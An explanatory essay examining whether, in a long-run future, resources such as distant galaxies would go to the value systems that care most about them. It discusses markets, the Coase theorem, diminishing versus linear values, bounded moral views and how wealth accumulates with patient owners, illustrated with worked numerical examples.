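# Will resources go to the values that care about them most in the long-run future?

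## What the claim says and what economics supports it

Some writers on the long-run future argue that resources will end up with whoever cares about them most. By resources they mean the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies, if people or their successors ever settle them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives a simple case in which most people hold ordinary moral views and think a flourishing Milky Way would be close to the best possible outcome. A much smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so they want every galaxy they can get. The majority has little use for the other galaxies, so it could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have all the others within reach. Each group would then have a future close to the best possible by its own standards, despite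 the minority's small size.

If the claim holds, a minority with good aims could bring about most of the possible good without persuading the majority. Because so much depends on the claim, it needs to be stated more precisely than it usually is.

A value system is a set of aims that guides how a person, group or other agent uses resources. "Values that care" is shorthand for the people and institutions who hold the values, and who own and trade the resources. The clearest statement of the claim is in *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay which calls it "Efficient Allocation": where value systems want different things, resources go "to whoever values them most". The essay lists five ways this could happen. Owners might trade in a market, bargain directly, or fight, with each spending most of its strength on what it most wants to hold. A single world authority might act on what humanity would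 want after reflection, or an autocrat might sort out his own competing preferences. The claim is stronger for not relying on markets alone, since they are only one of several ways in which societies allocate goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But what it means to value something "most" differs between the five. In a war it means being readiest to accept the losses of fighting, and under an autocrat it means whatever he ranks highest.

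### Coordinated self-interest or altruism

The claim comes from an older contrast between two stories that Christiano (2013) kept hearing and compared in *Why might the future be good?* In one, people in the future want the best for themselves, and by bargaining with each other they build a world that is good to live in. In the other, some of them are altruists who use their influence to make the world good. Someone who believes in coordinated self-interest has reason today to look after markets, governments and the management of side effects such as pollution. Someone who puts more weight on altruists has reason to spread altruistic values and strengthen the people who already have them.

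Christiano suspected that altruistic preferences would account for most of the value of the future even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. He argued that self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to ensure that each new generation has traits that lead to a happy life. He also expected the altruists' share to grow, because he thought selection favours patience. *Should we expect the future to be good?* disputes this last argument, in part on the grounds that religious and political fanatics also care strongly about the distant future.

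The efficient-allocation claim combines the two stories. It relies on self-interested people to coordinate through trade, and on altruists for a good outcome. The altruists no longer need to be numerous or to outgrow everyone else, as long as other people will sell to them cheaply. The claim also has the weaknesses of both stories, since bargaining may fail and the people who most want the spare galaxies may not be altruists.

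### Three meanings of "care about most"

Caring most about a resource can mean being willing to pay the most for it, having the strongest feelings about it, or having values whose returns diminish most slowly, so that the thousandth galaxy is still worth nearly as much as the first. Writers switch between these meanings, but markets respond directly only to willingness to pay.

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. Forethought illustrates trade with a multi-millionaire who longs to own every known Roman coin bearing a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a small fraction of the world's wealth but ends up with most of the coins, because each seller prefers his money to the coin. The example fairly shows how a niche desire can win, but the result depends on his wealth, since a schoolteacher who wanted the coins just as much would end up with only a few.

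In a standard formula, a person's utility (the number economists use to represent how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences) from two goods is α ln *x* + (1 − α) ln *y*, where α is the weight on good *x*. Whoever maximises this within a budget spends the fraction α of it on *x*, whatever the prices. Someone with 1,000 to spend and a weight of 0.1 therefore spends 100 on *x*, while someone with 50 to spend and a weight of 0.9 spends 45. The second person gives *x* nine times the weight but gets less than half as much of it. *When Do Markets Work?* (Li, Zenou and Zhou 2026) uses the same kind of function in a model where people's consumption also affects their neighbours. There too, consumption rises with a person's "effective endowment", which depends partly on their share of the initial resources. If caring most means being willing to pay most, then the claim is nearly true by definition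 wherever markets work well, but willingness to pay depends partly on starting shares (who owns or controls what before any trade).

Strength of feeling raises a different problem, because no trade reveals it. A utility function records which options a person prefers, and multiplying all its numbers by a thousand changes none of the person's choices. Saying that Ann cares more than Ben about a planet requires putting them on a common scale. There are many ways to do that, and nothing they do in a market settles which is right. One convention sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If Ann wants only this planet, getting it moves her from 0 to 1. If Ben wants a thousand planets equally, getting it moves him by a thousandth, so by this convention Ann cares a thousand times as much. Another convention might count the happy lives each of them would put on the planet, and Ben could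 score far higher.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, runs into the same difficulty when he asks how large the gains from trade between people with different moral views could be. If every moral theory agreed that trade made the world 10% better, that would be a rough answer. But he sees no clear way to average the percentages if the theories disagreed. So markets can't test how strongly people feel. A world authority could allocate resources by strength of feeling only after choosing a scale to measure it, and that choice would determine who gets the resources.

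Values also differ in how fast their returns diminish. They are linear when twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and diminishing when each further unit is worth less than the one before. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a utility function whose terms include one of each kind. The diminishing term is √*x*, where *x* is spending on food, shelter and personal luxuries. The linear term is 0.025*y*, where *y* is spending on a personal project with no natural limit, such as simulated copies of oneself. An extra dollar of *x* adds 1/(2√*x*), which is 0.05 when *x* is $100 and 0.025 when *x* is $400. An extra dollar of *y* always adds 0.025, so the first $400 goes to *x* and the rest to *y*. A person with $500 therefore spends 80% of it on *x*, and a person with $1 million spends 0.04%.

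A very rich person will thus spend nearly her whole budget on whichever of her preferences diminishes slowest. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts this argument but cautions that this preference need not be a kind one. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss for themselves exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies the way others collect coins. The argument also covers only one person's budget. Resources will move from people with diminishing values to people with linear ones only if each side has something the other wants.

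### What efficiency means, in numbers

Economists judge such exchanges by Pareto efficiency, which needs no common scale. An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off by their own standards without making someone else worse off by theirs. Ord applies this idea to moral views by plotting each option on a graph with one axis per view. He notes that the zero point and scale of the axes need not mean anything.

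Suppose two groups might own ten star systems near Earth and a thousand distant ones. The Settlers value each nearby system at 100 and each distant one at only 0.01, so additional systems are worth much less to them once they own their home region. The Expanders value every system at 1, regardless of its distance or how many they already have.

| | Settlers own | Worth to Settlers | Expanders own | Worth to Expanders |
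|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 near, 500 distant | 505 | 5 near, 500 distant | 505 |
| After a swap | 10 near, 100 distant | 1,001 | 0 near, 900 distant | 900 |
| Unequal shares | 10 near, 990 distant | 1,009.9 | 0 near, 10 distant | 10 |

The galaxy example describes the good case. Equal shares are inefficient because both groups gain if the Settlers trade 400 distant systems for five nearby ones. After that trade, no further change helps one group without hurting the other.

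The last row is also efficient. On the numbers as written, a distant system is worth a hundred times as much to an Expander as to a Settler, but the Settlers keep 990 of them because the Expanders own nothing that the Settlers lack. Multiplying the Settlers' numbers by 1,000 would make a distant system worth ten times as much to them as to the Expanders, without changing which trades are possible. Efficiency therefore does not entail that resources go to whoever gains most from them. The row does lend the claim some support, because the Settlers would give up a distant system for anything they valued at more than 0.01. If the Expanders could offer labour, votes, or a promise to leave some beloved place alone, they might get many distant systems for little in return.

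### Why the first welfare theorem does not reach moral values

The best-known economic result near the claim is the first welfare theorem. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) gives a rough statement of it: a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient whatever the initial endowments. The theorem requires everyone to take prices as given, with nobody big enough to move them or to haggle. Markets must be complete, which means that everything anyone cares about has a price, including delivery at any future date and under any turn of events. There must also be no external effects, so one person's use of resources may affect another's welfare only through prices. A more technical condition is that people always want at least a little more of something, which a fully satisfied Settler would violate.

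The proof is short for the case where people only exchange what they already have. Suppose some other division would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded her new bundle at the market prices, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have afforded something better. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than all the resources in the economy are worth. But they consist of those same resources, so there can be no such division.

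Each step of that proof assumes that people rank only their own bundles. Moral values violate this assumption because they concern what other people do. In an example of Ord's, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants her friend Paul to stop eating meat. Ord notes that economists' definition of preferences officially includes moral ones like hers, though economists pay this little attention. When Paul buys a steak, he makes the world worse in Victoria's view, and the price he pays does not include her loss. The same is true when the owner of a galaxy fills it with something that someone far away finds morally abhorrent, or merely wasteful.

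One could rescue the theorem by ignoring such preferences. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) objects that standard welfare economics does this, and so counts it as an improvement when one person grows endlessly richer while nobody else gains. In favor of ignoring them, *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) cites an argument by the economist Paul Milgrom that if one person cares about another's consumption, a welfare analysis that includes this concern counts the same consumption twice. Ignoring these preferences may make sense for judging a tax or a dam, but it doesn't help here, because an analysis that leaves out moral aims cannot show whether people who have them get what they want.

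Li and colleagues use a two-person example to show why markets do badly once the aims are included again. Clara and David both consume goods *x* and *y*, and Clara also benefits from the *y* that David consumes, at 70% of the value of consuming it herself. If she gives David a unit of *y*, she loses one unit and gets back the equivalent of 0.7, so her net loss is 0.3. In a market she takes David's consumption as given and overlooks this benefit. She therefore keeps too much *y*, and both would be better off if she gave David some in return for a modest amount of *x*.

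The market outcome is efficient again when David benefits from Clara's *y* to the same degree, because the two distortions then match. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for their model. The equilibrium is efficient exactly when the pattern of who affects whom lines up in a certain way across all goods, for instance when it is the same for every good. There is no obvious reason for moral concerns to meet this condition. Victoria, for example, minds Paul's consumption of steak but not of shoes, and Paul has no matching concern about her consumption. Markets can also be inefficient when people care about each other's welfare. For this case, earlier economists found a condition under which markets can reach any efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution of income. As *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) recounts, they also showed by example that the same condition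 does not guarantee an efficient market outcome.

### The Coase theorem and its conditions

The claim therefore relies on a different result, the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. If rights are clear, deals are enforceable, and bargaining costs are close to zero, the parties will bargain to a Pareto-efficient outcome, with external effects taken into account, no matter who holds the rights at the start. This is because if an outcome is inefficient, some change, with compensation where necessary, would benefit at least one party and harm none, so someone has a reason to propose it and no one has a reason to refuse.

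Suppose that eating meat is worth $1,000 a year to Paul, and that Victoria would pay $1,500 a year to have him give it up. If Paul has the right to eat meat, she pays him to stop. If she has the right to forbid it, he won't offer her enough to change her mind. Paul gives up meat in both cases, and the rights only determine whether Victoria has to pay him.

This result holds only if Victoria's valuation is the same whoever holds the right, and often it would not be. Suppose she can afford to pay only $300 a year but would not accept less than $5,000 to permit something she thinks terrible. Then Paul eats meat if he holds the right and abstains if she does. Both outcomes are efficient. Under the Coase theorem, the parties will make every mutually agreeable deal, but who ends up with the resource can still depend on who held the rights at first.

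Its conditions are demanding too. Nobody clearly owns distant galaxies. On enforcement, Ord divides the trust that moral trade requires into two kinds. Victoria must be able to tell that Paul is keeping to his diet, and checks, penalties or money held in escrow can help with this. She must also believe that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord thinks contract law cannot help with. Forethought expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make contracts iron-clad and transaction costs very small relative to the gains. That would help a lot with verification. It is less clear how a better contract could show what Paul would have done without one, though much better predictions of his behavior might.

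Hidden information makes bargaining harder even among people who wish each other well. In the models of *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025), only a high degree of altruism leads to efficient deals. In some settings even a very high degree may not be enough, because a seller who cannot tell how much each buyer values the good may still exclude the buyers who value it least. Free-riding is another obstacle. Forethought finds that when a deal needs thousands or millions of contributors, each has a reason to let the others pay, even when bargaining is easy.

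So economics supports something narrower than the slogan. Where rights are clear and deals are cheap and enforceable, people can acquire what others hold lightly, provided they have something to give in return. Whether that adds up to resources going to the values that care about them most depends on facts about the particular future, and a judge of the claim can take them in this order:

1. How much does each value system gain from more resources, and does it ever have enough?
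2. Before anyone bargains, does wealth drift towards owners who are willing to wait?
3. Do some values lose out in an open contest for territory and power, whatever they would have paid?
4. Given what each party then holds, which trades would they make, and who would gain from them?
5. Does anybody pay for the goods that nearly everyone values a little?
6. What would threats do to the outcome?
7. Who holds power at the start, and which uses and trades do the rules forbid?
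8. If the resulting allocation is efficient, how good is it, and by whose lights?

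## Find how much each set of values gains from more resources

In the galaxy example, the majority sells cheaply because a second galaxy is worth little to it. To judge whether people in an imagined future would do the same, we need a demand profile for each value system, which records what its holders want and how much they would give for another unit once they already own a lot.

### What goes into a demand profile

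The most important entry is how fast returns fall, which can be estimated by asking which gambles people would accept. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) assigns extinction a value of 0 and one of the best futures humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. Any other future is worth *p* if a person would be equally happy with that future for certain or with a gamble that gives a chance *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise. Someone who thinks a flourishing Milky Way is about as good as things can get might value it at 0.9, while a total utilitarian who counts all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally would value it at one in 20 billion.

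The profile should also cover preferences about place, time and risk, and Forethought gives examples of each. Some groups might care especially about our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. Some might want resources soon, to help people already alive. Attitudes to risk will matter even in a very advanced society, because it may have no way of knowing whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

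Suppose a claim on distant space has a one-in-ten chance of delivering 100 galaxies. To someone who values galaxies by the square root of their number, the claim is worth 0.1 × √100 = 1, the same as one guaranteed galaxy. To someone with linear values, it is worth ten guaranteed galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* infers from differences like this that people with diminishing values will trade away most of their resources, giving up risky holdings far from Earth for safe ones nearby. If so, even a small number of people with linear values could decide what happens in most of space, and the people who traded it to them would be satisfied with the exchange.

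A single number can't capture how quickly a person's gains from extra resources diminish. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* used hypothetical choices to estimate how sharply people's utility curves bend, on the usual scale where 0 is linear, 0.5 is a square root and 1 is logarithmic. It reports medians from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on whether the choices concerned risk, timing, inequality or altruism. Repeated measures of the same attitude agreed closely, with correlations above 0.8, but the correlation between altruism and risk aversion was only about 0.3. Someone's caution about gambles may therefore be a poor guide to their attitude to giving.

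### What a millionfold increase in wealth does

The earlier budget example had one want with diminishing returns and one with linear returns. In the table below, a person has four wants and spends each dollar wherever it adds most. The last two columns leave out the linear want.

| Want | Value of spending *s* dollars | Out of $10,000 | Out of $10 billion | Out of $10,000, no linear want | Out of $10 billion, no linear want |
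|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 2*s* up to $2,500, then nothing more | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Logarithmic | 2,500 ln *s* | $2,500 | $2,500 | $3,257 | $5.0 million |
| Square-root | 100√*s* | $2,500 | $2,500 | $4,243 | $9.995 billion |
| Linear | *s* | $2,500 | $9,999,992,500 | – | – |

She divides $10,000 equally among her wants, but with a million times as much, she spends all but $7,500 on the linear want. Only the capped want is fully satisfied. She would still benefit from spending more on the logarithmic and square-root wants, but beyond $2,500 on either, another dollar adds less than it would on the linear want, where each dollar always adds 1.

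Without the linear want, she would spend nearly all of a large fortune on the square-root want. When spending grows a millionfold, the value of the next dollar falls a millionfold for a logarithmic want but only a thousandfold for a square-root one. So she can spend nearly all of a large fortune on a want that isn't linear, as long as the value of the next dollar falls faster for her other wants. If all her wants were logarithmic, she would divide $10 billion in the same proportions as $10,000.

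The share spent on the linear want depends on wealth per owner. If a million people like her share the $10 billion, each has $10,000 and spends a quarter of it on the linear want. Forethought makes the same point about a dictator, whose personal wants are satisfied sooner than the combined wants of many people with the same total wealth.

### Arguments that future values will be mostly linear

The table illustrates the simplest argument, which Forethought applies to people who become extremely rich after superintelligence arrives. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that people will have linear wants.

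Billionaires' spending offers some evidence of how much people's values gain from more resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, so giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. The purpose of the reinvested money is unclear. It might serve a linear want for wealth or influence, be waiting for a later cause, or pile up because its owner can't think what else to buy. The 6% figure is therefore some evidence against the hope that great wealth turns people into altruists, but not against linear wants in general. Wealthy people might instead want bigger works of art than their rivals have, and that want may never be satisfied, because the rivals can keep building too.

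A more theoretical argument comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. A view is separable if the existence of people unaffected by a choice never changes which option is better. Separability is attractive because it seems odd that how well the ancient Egyptians lived should affect whom we create today. Forethought cites a result by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, the only separable views are linear in population size at any given level of wellbeing. These are the critical-level views, on which each life adds its wellbeing minus some fixed amount. In total utilitarianism, that amount is zero.

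The result rules out diminishing values, such as the square root of total wellbeing, only if separability is also required for gambles. Ranking populations by the square root of their total wellbeing gives the same order as ranking them by the total, so the square-root rule is also separable when every outcome is certain. With gambles, it is not. Suppose the choice is between 40 units of wellbeing for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The square-root rule favours the certain 40, by 6.3 to 5. If 10,000 units already exist elsewhere, it favours the gamble, by 100.25 to 100.20. Even if we require separability for gambles, the argument is only about which moral views are defensible, not whether people will hold them or act on them rather than on their private wants.

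Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even people who believe value has an upper limit should treat humanity's contribution as practically linear if they assess the universe as a whole. Their reason is that the universe probably contains many other civilisations, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the universe's value is the square root of the amount of good in it, and humanity can add one unit. If nothing else exists, the first half-unit adds 0.71 and the second only 0.29. If a million units exist elsewhere, the amounts of value the two halves add differ by about one part in four million.

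But a curve that is nearly straight can also be nearly flat. For example, the formula *g*/(1 + *g*) rises towards 1 as the amount of good *g* increases. If a million units of good exist elsewhere, one more unit adds about a trillionth. Suppose someone values good this way, values spending *x* dollars on luxuries at √*x*, and can buy one unit of good for a dollar. She would spend about $250 billion trillion on luxuries before giving anything. Her moral view is linear in practice, but it has almost no effect on what she does unless she gives it an enormous weight.

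Even total utilitarians might not value resources linearly in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that total utilitarians could aim to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. They would then try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success.

### Giving a fixed share

The way people give today suggests that most don't have linear values. According to Forethought, people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give much more. They seem to set aside a fixed share of their resources regardless of how much good it does. Forethought cites no study for this, so it is a plausible observation rather than an established finding.

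The logarithmic formula from the discussion of willingness to pay, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas utility function, reproduces the pattern. If the cost of saving a life halves, someone whose preferences follow this formula saves twice as many lives but spends no more on saving them. She also doesn't become more altruistic as she gets richer. If she puts a weight of 0.1 on doing good, she always spends nine-tenths of her wealth on private ends.

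Forethought suggests one reason why people might behave this way. Imagine a person as two negotiators, one who cares only about private goods and one who cares only about widely shared ones. Nash bargaining, a standard solution, maximises the product of their gains. If their gains are *x*^0.9 and *g*^0.1, where *x* and *g* are the amounts spent on each kind of good, the product is a Cobb-Douglas function and the person spends 10% on shared goods at every level of wealth. But this depends on the two gains having the same form. If they are ln *x* and *g*, the best split has *g* = *x* ln *x*, and the share spent on shared goods rises from about 88% of a $10,000 budget to about 95% of a $10 billion one. The second negotiator also counts only what this person spends, not the total good in the world, which resembles a wish to contribute more than a wish for a good universe.

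*Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* found in its survey that marginal utility fell fastest in choices involving altruism. Optimists about wealth usually assume the opposite, that altruistic wants are satisfied more slowly than selfish ones. The rate of decline also varied most between people for altruism, so there may be a minority for whom the value of giving more falls slowly. The choices were hypothetical and did not involve resources on the scale of galaxies, but there is little other direct evidence.

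### Moral views with an upper limit

Many people have bounded moral views, meaning they think there is a limit to how good things could get. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can be as long as her friends and family live good lives and nothing abjectly bad happens. They suspect that most people's moral rankings today aren't consistent enough to express in numbers.

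Someone like this can resist the argument about zooming in, because she cares about the difference people here make, not the total value of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can favour an option that makes the universe's prospects worse overall. This objection is serious, but it may not change many minds outside philosophy. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* concedes that "humanity forever" views, which it contrasts with views more open to changes in values, are "not totally doomed".

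People with bounded views may still make large demands on others. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star takes someone halfway to her limit for good things, and she counts bad things separately on a matching scale. If civilisation spreads to all 10^22 reachable stars, the good side comes very close to its limit. But if just one of those stars holds nothing but suffering, the bad side reaches half of its own limit, and the total falls to just below half of the maximum. She has no use for another galaxy, but she would give up a lot for a say in how other people use theirs. She would be much easier to satisfy if she subtracted the bad from the good before applying the limit. A demand profile therefore needs to record how much people would give up to prevent bad outcomes, as well as to own resources.

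MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view that is harder to classify. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a first draft, he starts from the idea that a universe full of copies of the best life would be worse than one with a huge variety of excellent lives. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a little of the area around it, and each spot has a maximum brightness. A world's value is the total brightness of its good experiences minus the total for its bad ones. In his simplified version, a spot with *x* units of wellbeing has brightness *x*/(1 + *x*). Ignoring spill-over to neighbouring spots, nine units at one spot are worth 0.9, while one unit at each of nine spots is worth 4.5.

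Someone who holds this view would use another galaxy to create new kinds of life, and how much she wants it depends on what already exists. She also gains, without using her own resources, whenever other owners create good lives unlike the ones she creates. The argument from separability does not apply to her, because variety depends on how lives differ from one another, and MacAskill deliberately gives up separability.

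She might still compete for nearly every galaxy. MacAskill prefers versions in which value rises almost in a straight line until near-copies are extremely common, and one of his formulas stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to the limit. He imagines that reaching that halfway point with a single kind of life might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, or about 100 trillion around every reachable star.

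If the universe is infinite, other civilisations may already have filled every part of the landscape that humanity could reach. MacAskill concedes that this may well be the case. He leans towards a repair in which further lives would still add an infinitesimal amount, rather than nothing, but any ordinary want would outweigh an infinitesimal gain. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raises a worse consequence in a comment. If other people have already saturated the relevant kinds of bliss and torment, it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person can eat a sweet. Whether or not the view survives such objections, it shows that a person can be an impartial altruist on a cosmic scale without having linear values. Her demand for galaxies could be almost unlimited or almost nil, depending on what the rest of the universe contains.

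### How many rivals the altruists would have

There is a fairly good case that very rich people will have some want that diminishes only slowly as they get more resources. The case that this want will be altruistic is much weaker, so altruists should expect non-altruists to have such wants too. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up roughly 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. They think altruists will be overrepresented in that group because few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and altruists are unusually likely to. But reflection and great wealth could lead many other people to develop approximately linear preferences.

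If *N* is 1,000, altruists are 0.1% of everyone and 1% of the people with linear preferences. Assuming all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population does. The guess isn't based on data. Altruists also disagree among themselves, so the share with any particular moral view would be even smaller.

These rivals matter because they want the same spare galaxies. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share, the nine-tenths of people with diminishing values sell almost all their distant holdings, and every linear buyer can offer similar terms. The altruists' share of the galaxies then grows tenfold, from 0.1% to about 1%. But a total utilitarian among them would get at most about 1% of what she hoped for from her own holdings, compared with nearly everything in the original example. She may also get little from the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue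 that on a linear view the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so a galaxy of someone else's monuments could be close to worthless to her. People with linear values can still trade with each other, but none of them will give up galaxies for little in return just because they already have plenty.

The number of rivals also depends on when people bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who bargain while they are still fairly poor might get most of what they want from goods they can soon have enough of, such as comfort and security. The person in the table with $10,000 might give up her claim to distant space in return for these goods. With $10 billion, she would already have them, and more space might be the only thing she still wanted.

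## Check whether wealth moves towards patient owners

How much the holders of each value system can buy depends on how much they own when the bargaining begins. That could be centuries from now, and in the meantime some owners will save while others spend. If Christiano was right that selection favours patience, people who care about the distant future will have much more to bargain with than they have today.

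### Christiano's argument

Nearly every long-term aim gives people a reason to gather resources first. Suppose Ada wants to fill the universe with happy people and Bruno wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Ada uses all her resources to make people happy now, Bruno will take everything else. So she will expand as he does, or join others to stop him, and use her share later. Ada and Bruno behave alike while they compete, so competition gives selfishness no advantage.

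People who care about what happens later have an advantage. Patient investors spend less of their returns and end up richer. People who care about future generations may have more children. Someone who wants to shape government in a hundred years will use her political influence for that and leave this year's victories to others. Christiano concluded that the future a thousand years from now will mostly reflect the wishes of people who already care about it today.

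Christiano gave two reasons why history doesn't look much like this. First, animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They have short-sighted drives, so evolution could favour only drives that happen to make them multiply. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake expand more easily than those that would have to choose growth as a means to something else. Second, people pass on their values badly. Children form their own views, and a foundation slowly drifts towards the values of the staff it can recruit. Christiano thought machine intelligence might change this, if its makers could choose the next generation's values directly. His explanation is plausible, but it means that patient people gain influence for their values only where they can pass those values on intact.

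### How long it takes

Economists describe patience with a discount rate ρ, the yearly rate at which the weight a person gives to future wellbeing falls as it gets further away. Under the logarithmic formula used earlier, people spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each good. We can treat each year's spending as a separate good whose weight falls at rate ρ. The weights on all years from now on add up to 1/ρ times this year's weight, so a person spends the fraction ρ of her wealth each year. If her wealth earns interest at a fixed rate *r*, it grows at *r* − ρ.

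Suppose one owner discounts at 0.1% a year and starts with 1% of all wealth, while the owner of the other 99% discounts at 2%. The patient owner's wealth grows 1.9 percentage points faster, so she overtakes the other owner after ln(99)/0.019 years, or about 242. The interest rate doesn't affect this result. The table also shows what happens if she loses a further 0.5% of her wealth each year, or has to spend 5% of it.

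| Years | Patient owner's share | With a further 0.5% yearly loss | If she must spend 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 3.9% | 0.05% |
| 242 | 50% | 23% | less than 0.001% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 92% | less than 0.001% |

Her starting share matters surprisingly little, since she would overtake in about 1,090 years even if she started with a billionth of all wealth instead of a hundredth. The date of the bargain matters a great deal, because if people divide up distant space within the next 50 years, her share will have had almost no time to grow.

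### Ramsey's conjecture

The interest rate can't stay fixed if one owner keeps accumulating capital, because each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy that has settled down and in which nobody can borrow. Interest falls as people save, until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household, which then has no reason to change its savings. For everyone else, interest is now too low to make saving worthwhile, so they own no capital and live on their wages.

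Proving that an economy will reach this state is harder. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) describes exceptions that economists found in models where time moves in steps. In one of them, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger treat time as continuous, as Ramsey did, and prove that the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onward, even if it starts with nothing but its wages.

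*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds newcomers with no wealth to a model in which households live forever, foresee all prices and never change their discount rates. In some cases the most patient still own everything, and in others less patient people keep some capital. Fairly ordinary policies, such as public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital, can move the economy from the first outcome to the second, although the patient might still own most of the capital.

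Some evidence from outside the models supports the basic mechanism. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances* uses international surveys and finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting surpluses with the rest of the world and accumulate foreign assets. Countries differ in many other ways, so this only mildly supports a prediction that spans centuries.

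### Patient people also need accurate beliefs

A patient owner can still lose everything by investing badly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which traders keep consuming in the long run when the future is uncertain. They showed that in any Pareto-efficient allocation of the economies they studied, the answer depends only on people's discount factors and beliefs. A discount factor, β, is the weight someone puts on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. For events that repeat with fixed odds, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index:

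*s* = ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the true probability of each event and *q* is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Suppose a fair coin decides each year which of two assets pays out. The patient owner from the table thinks heads has a 60% chance. Her discounting lowers her index by 0.001 and her mistake lowers it by 0.0204, so her index is −0.0214. The impatient owner has correct beliefs and a higher index, −0.02, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth. A movement with confident but wrong views about the future could save for centuries and still lose its money to people who care much less about the future.

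Even people with correct beliefs may lose wealth to others if markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade on every possible event. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how over-optimistic traders can bid up an asset's price so far that well-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and so lose their share of wealth. Incomplete markets are the more realistic case, because nobody today can buy insurance against events in distant galaxies, or trade most of what people with cosmic aims care about.

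*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists rapid growth in consumption among the conditions under which markets may fail to select for correct beliefs. With growth, who gains wealth also depends on the curvature of each person's utility (γ, on the scale used earlier). If everyone's beliefs are correct and the economy grows at rate *g*, the 2008 survey implies that wealth moves towards whoever has the lowest ρ + γ*g*.

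At 3% growth, someone with logarithmic values (γ = 1) and a discount rate of 0.1% scores 3.1%. Someone with square-root values (γ = 0.5) and a discount rate of 1.5% scores 3.0%. Wealth moves towards the second person because the score is lower, even though the discount rate is fifteen times as high. People in a growing economy expect to be richer later, so an extra dollar in the future is worth much less to the first person than a dollar now, and she saves less. This is one of the better arguments for the efficient-allocation claim, because growth moves wealth towards people whose values are close to linear even before anyone trades. Once growth ends, the curvature term disappears and only the discount rate matters.

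### Patient philanthropy in practice

Some people have proposed using these forces on purpose. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) calculate that $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes about $17 million in 200 years. The economist Philip Trammell also gives an example that doesn't require centuries of compounding. A hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% as much as owning it. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore gets the use of the land after the first century for about a tenth of its price. The trade also suits the lease buyer, because he gives little weight to anything that happens after the lease ends.

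Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, argues that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. According to Forethought's profile, *Philip Trammell*, his research motivated the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund. The theory is more complicated when patient and impatient donors support the same cause. In the simplest models of Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the patient donor spends nothing early on and the impatient one spends nothing later. The impatient donor can use up his money first because he knows the patient one will pay for the later years. The patient donor's share of wealth grows, but she loses some control over how their combined budget is spread over time. Even so, Trammell finds that the smaller a patient donor's share of the initial money, the larger the proportion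 of her potential impact she typically loses if she has to spend on an impatient schedule.

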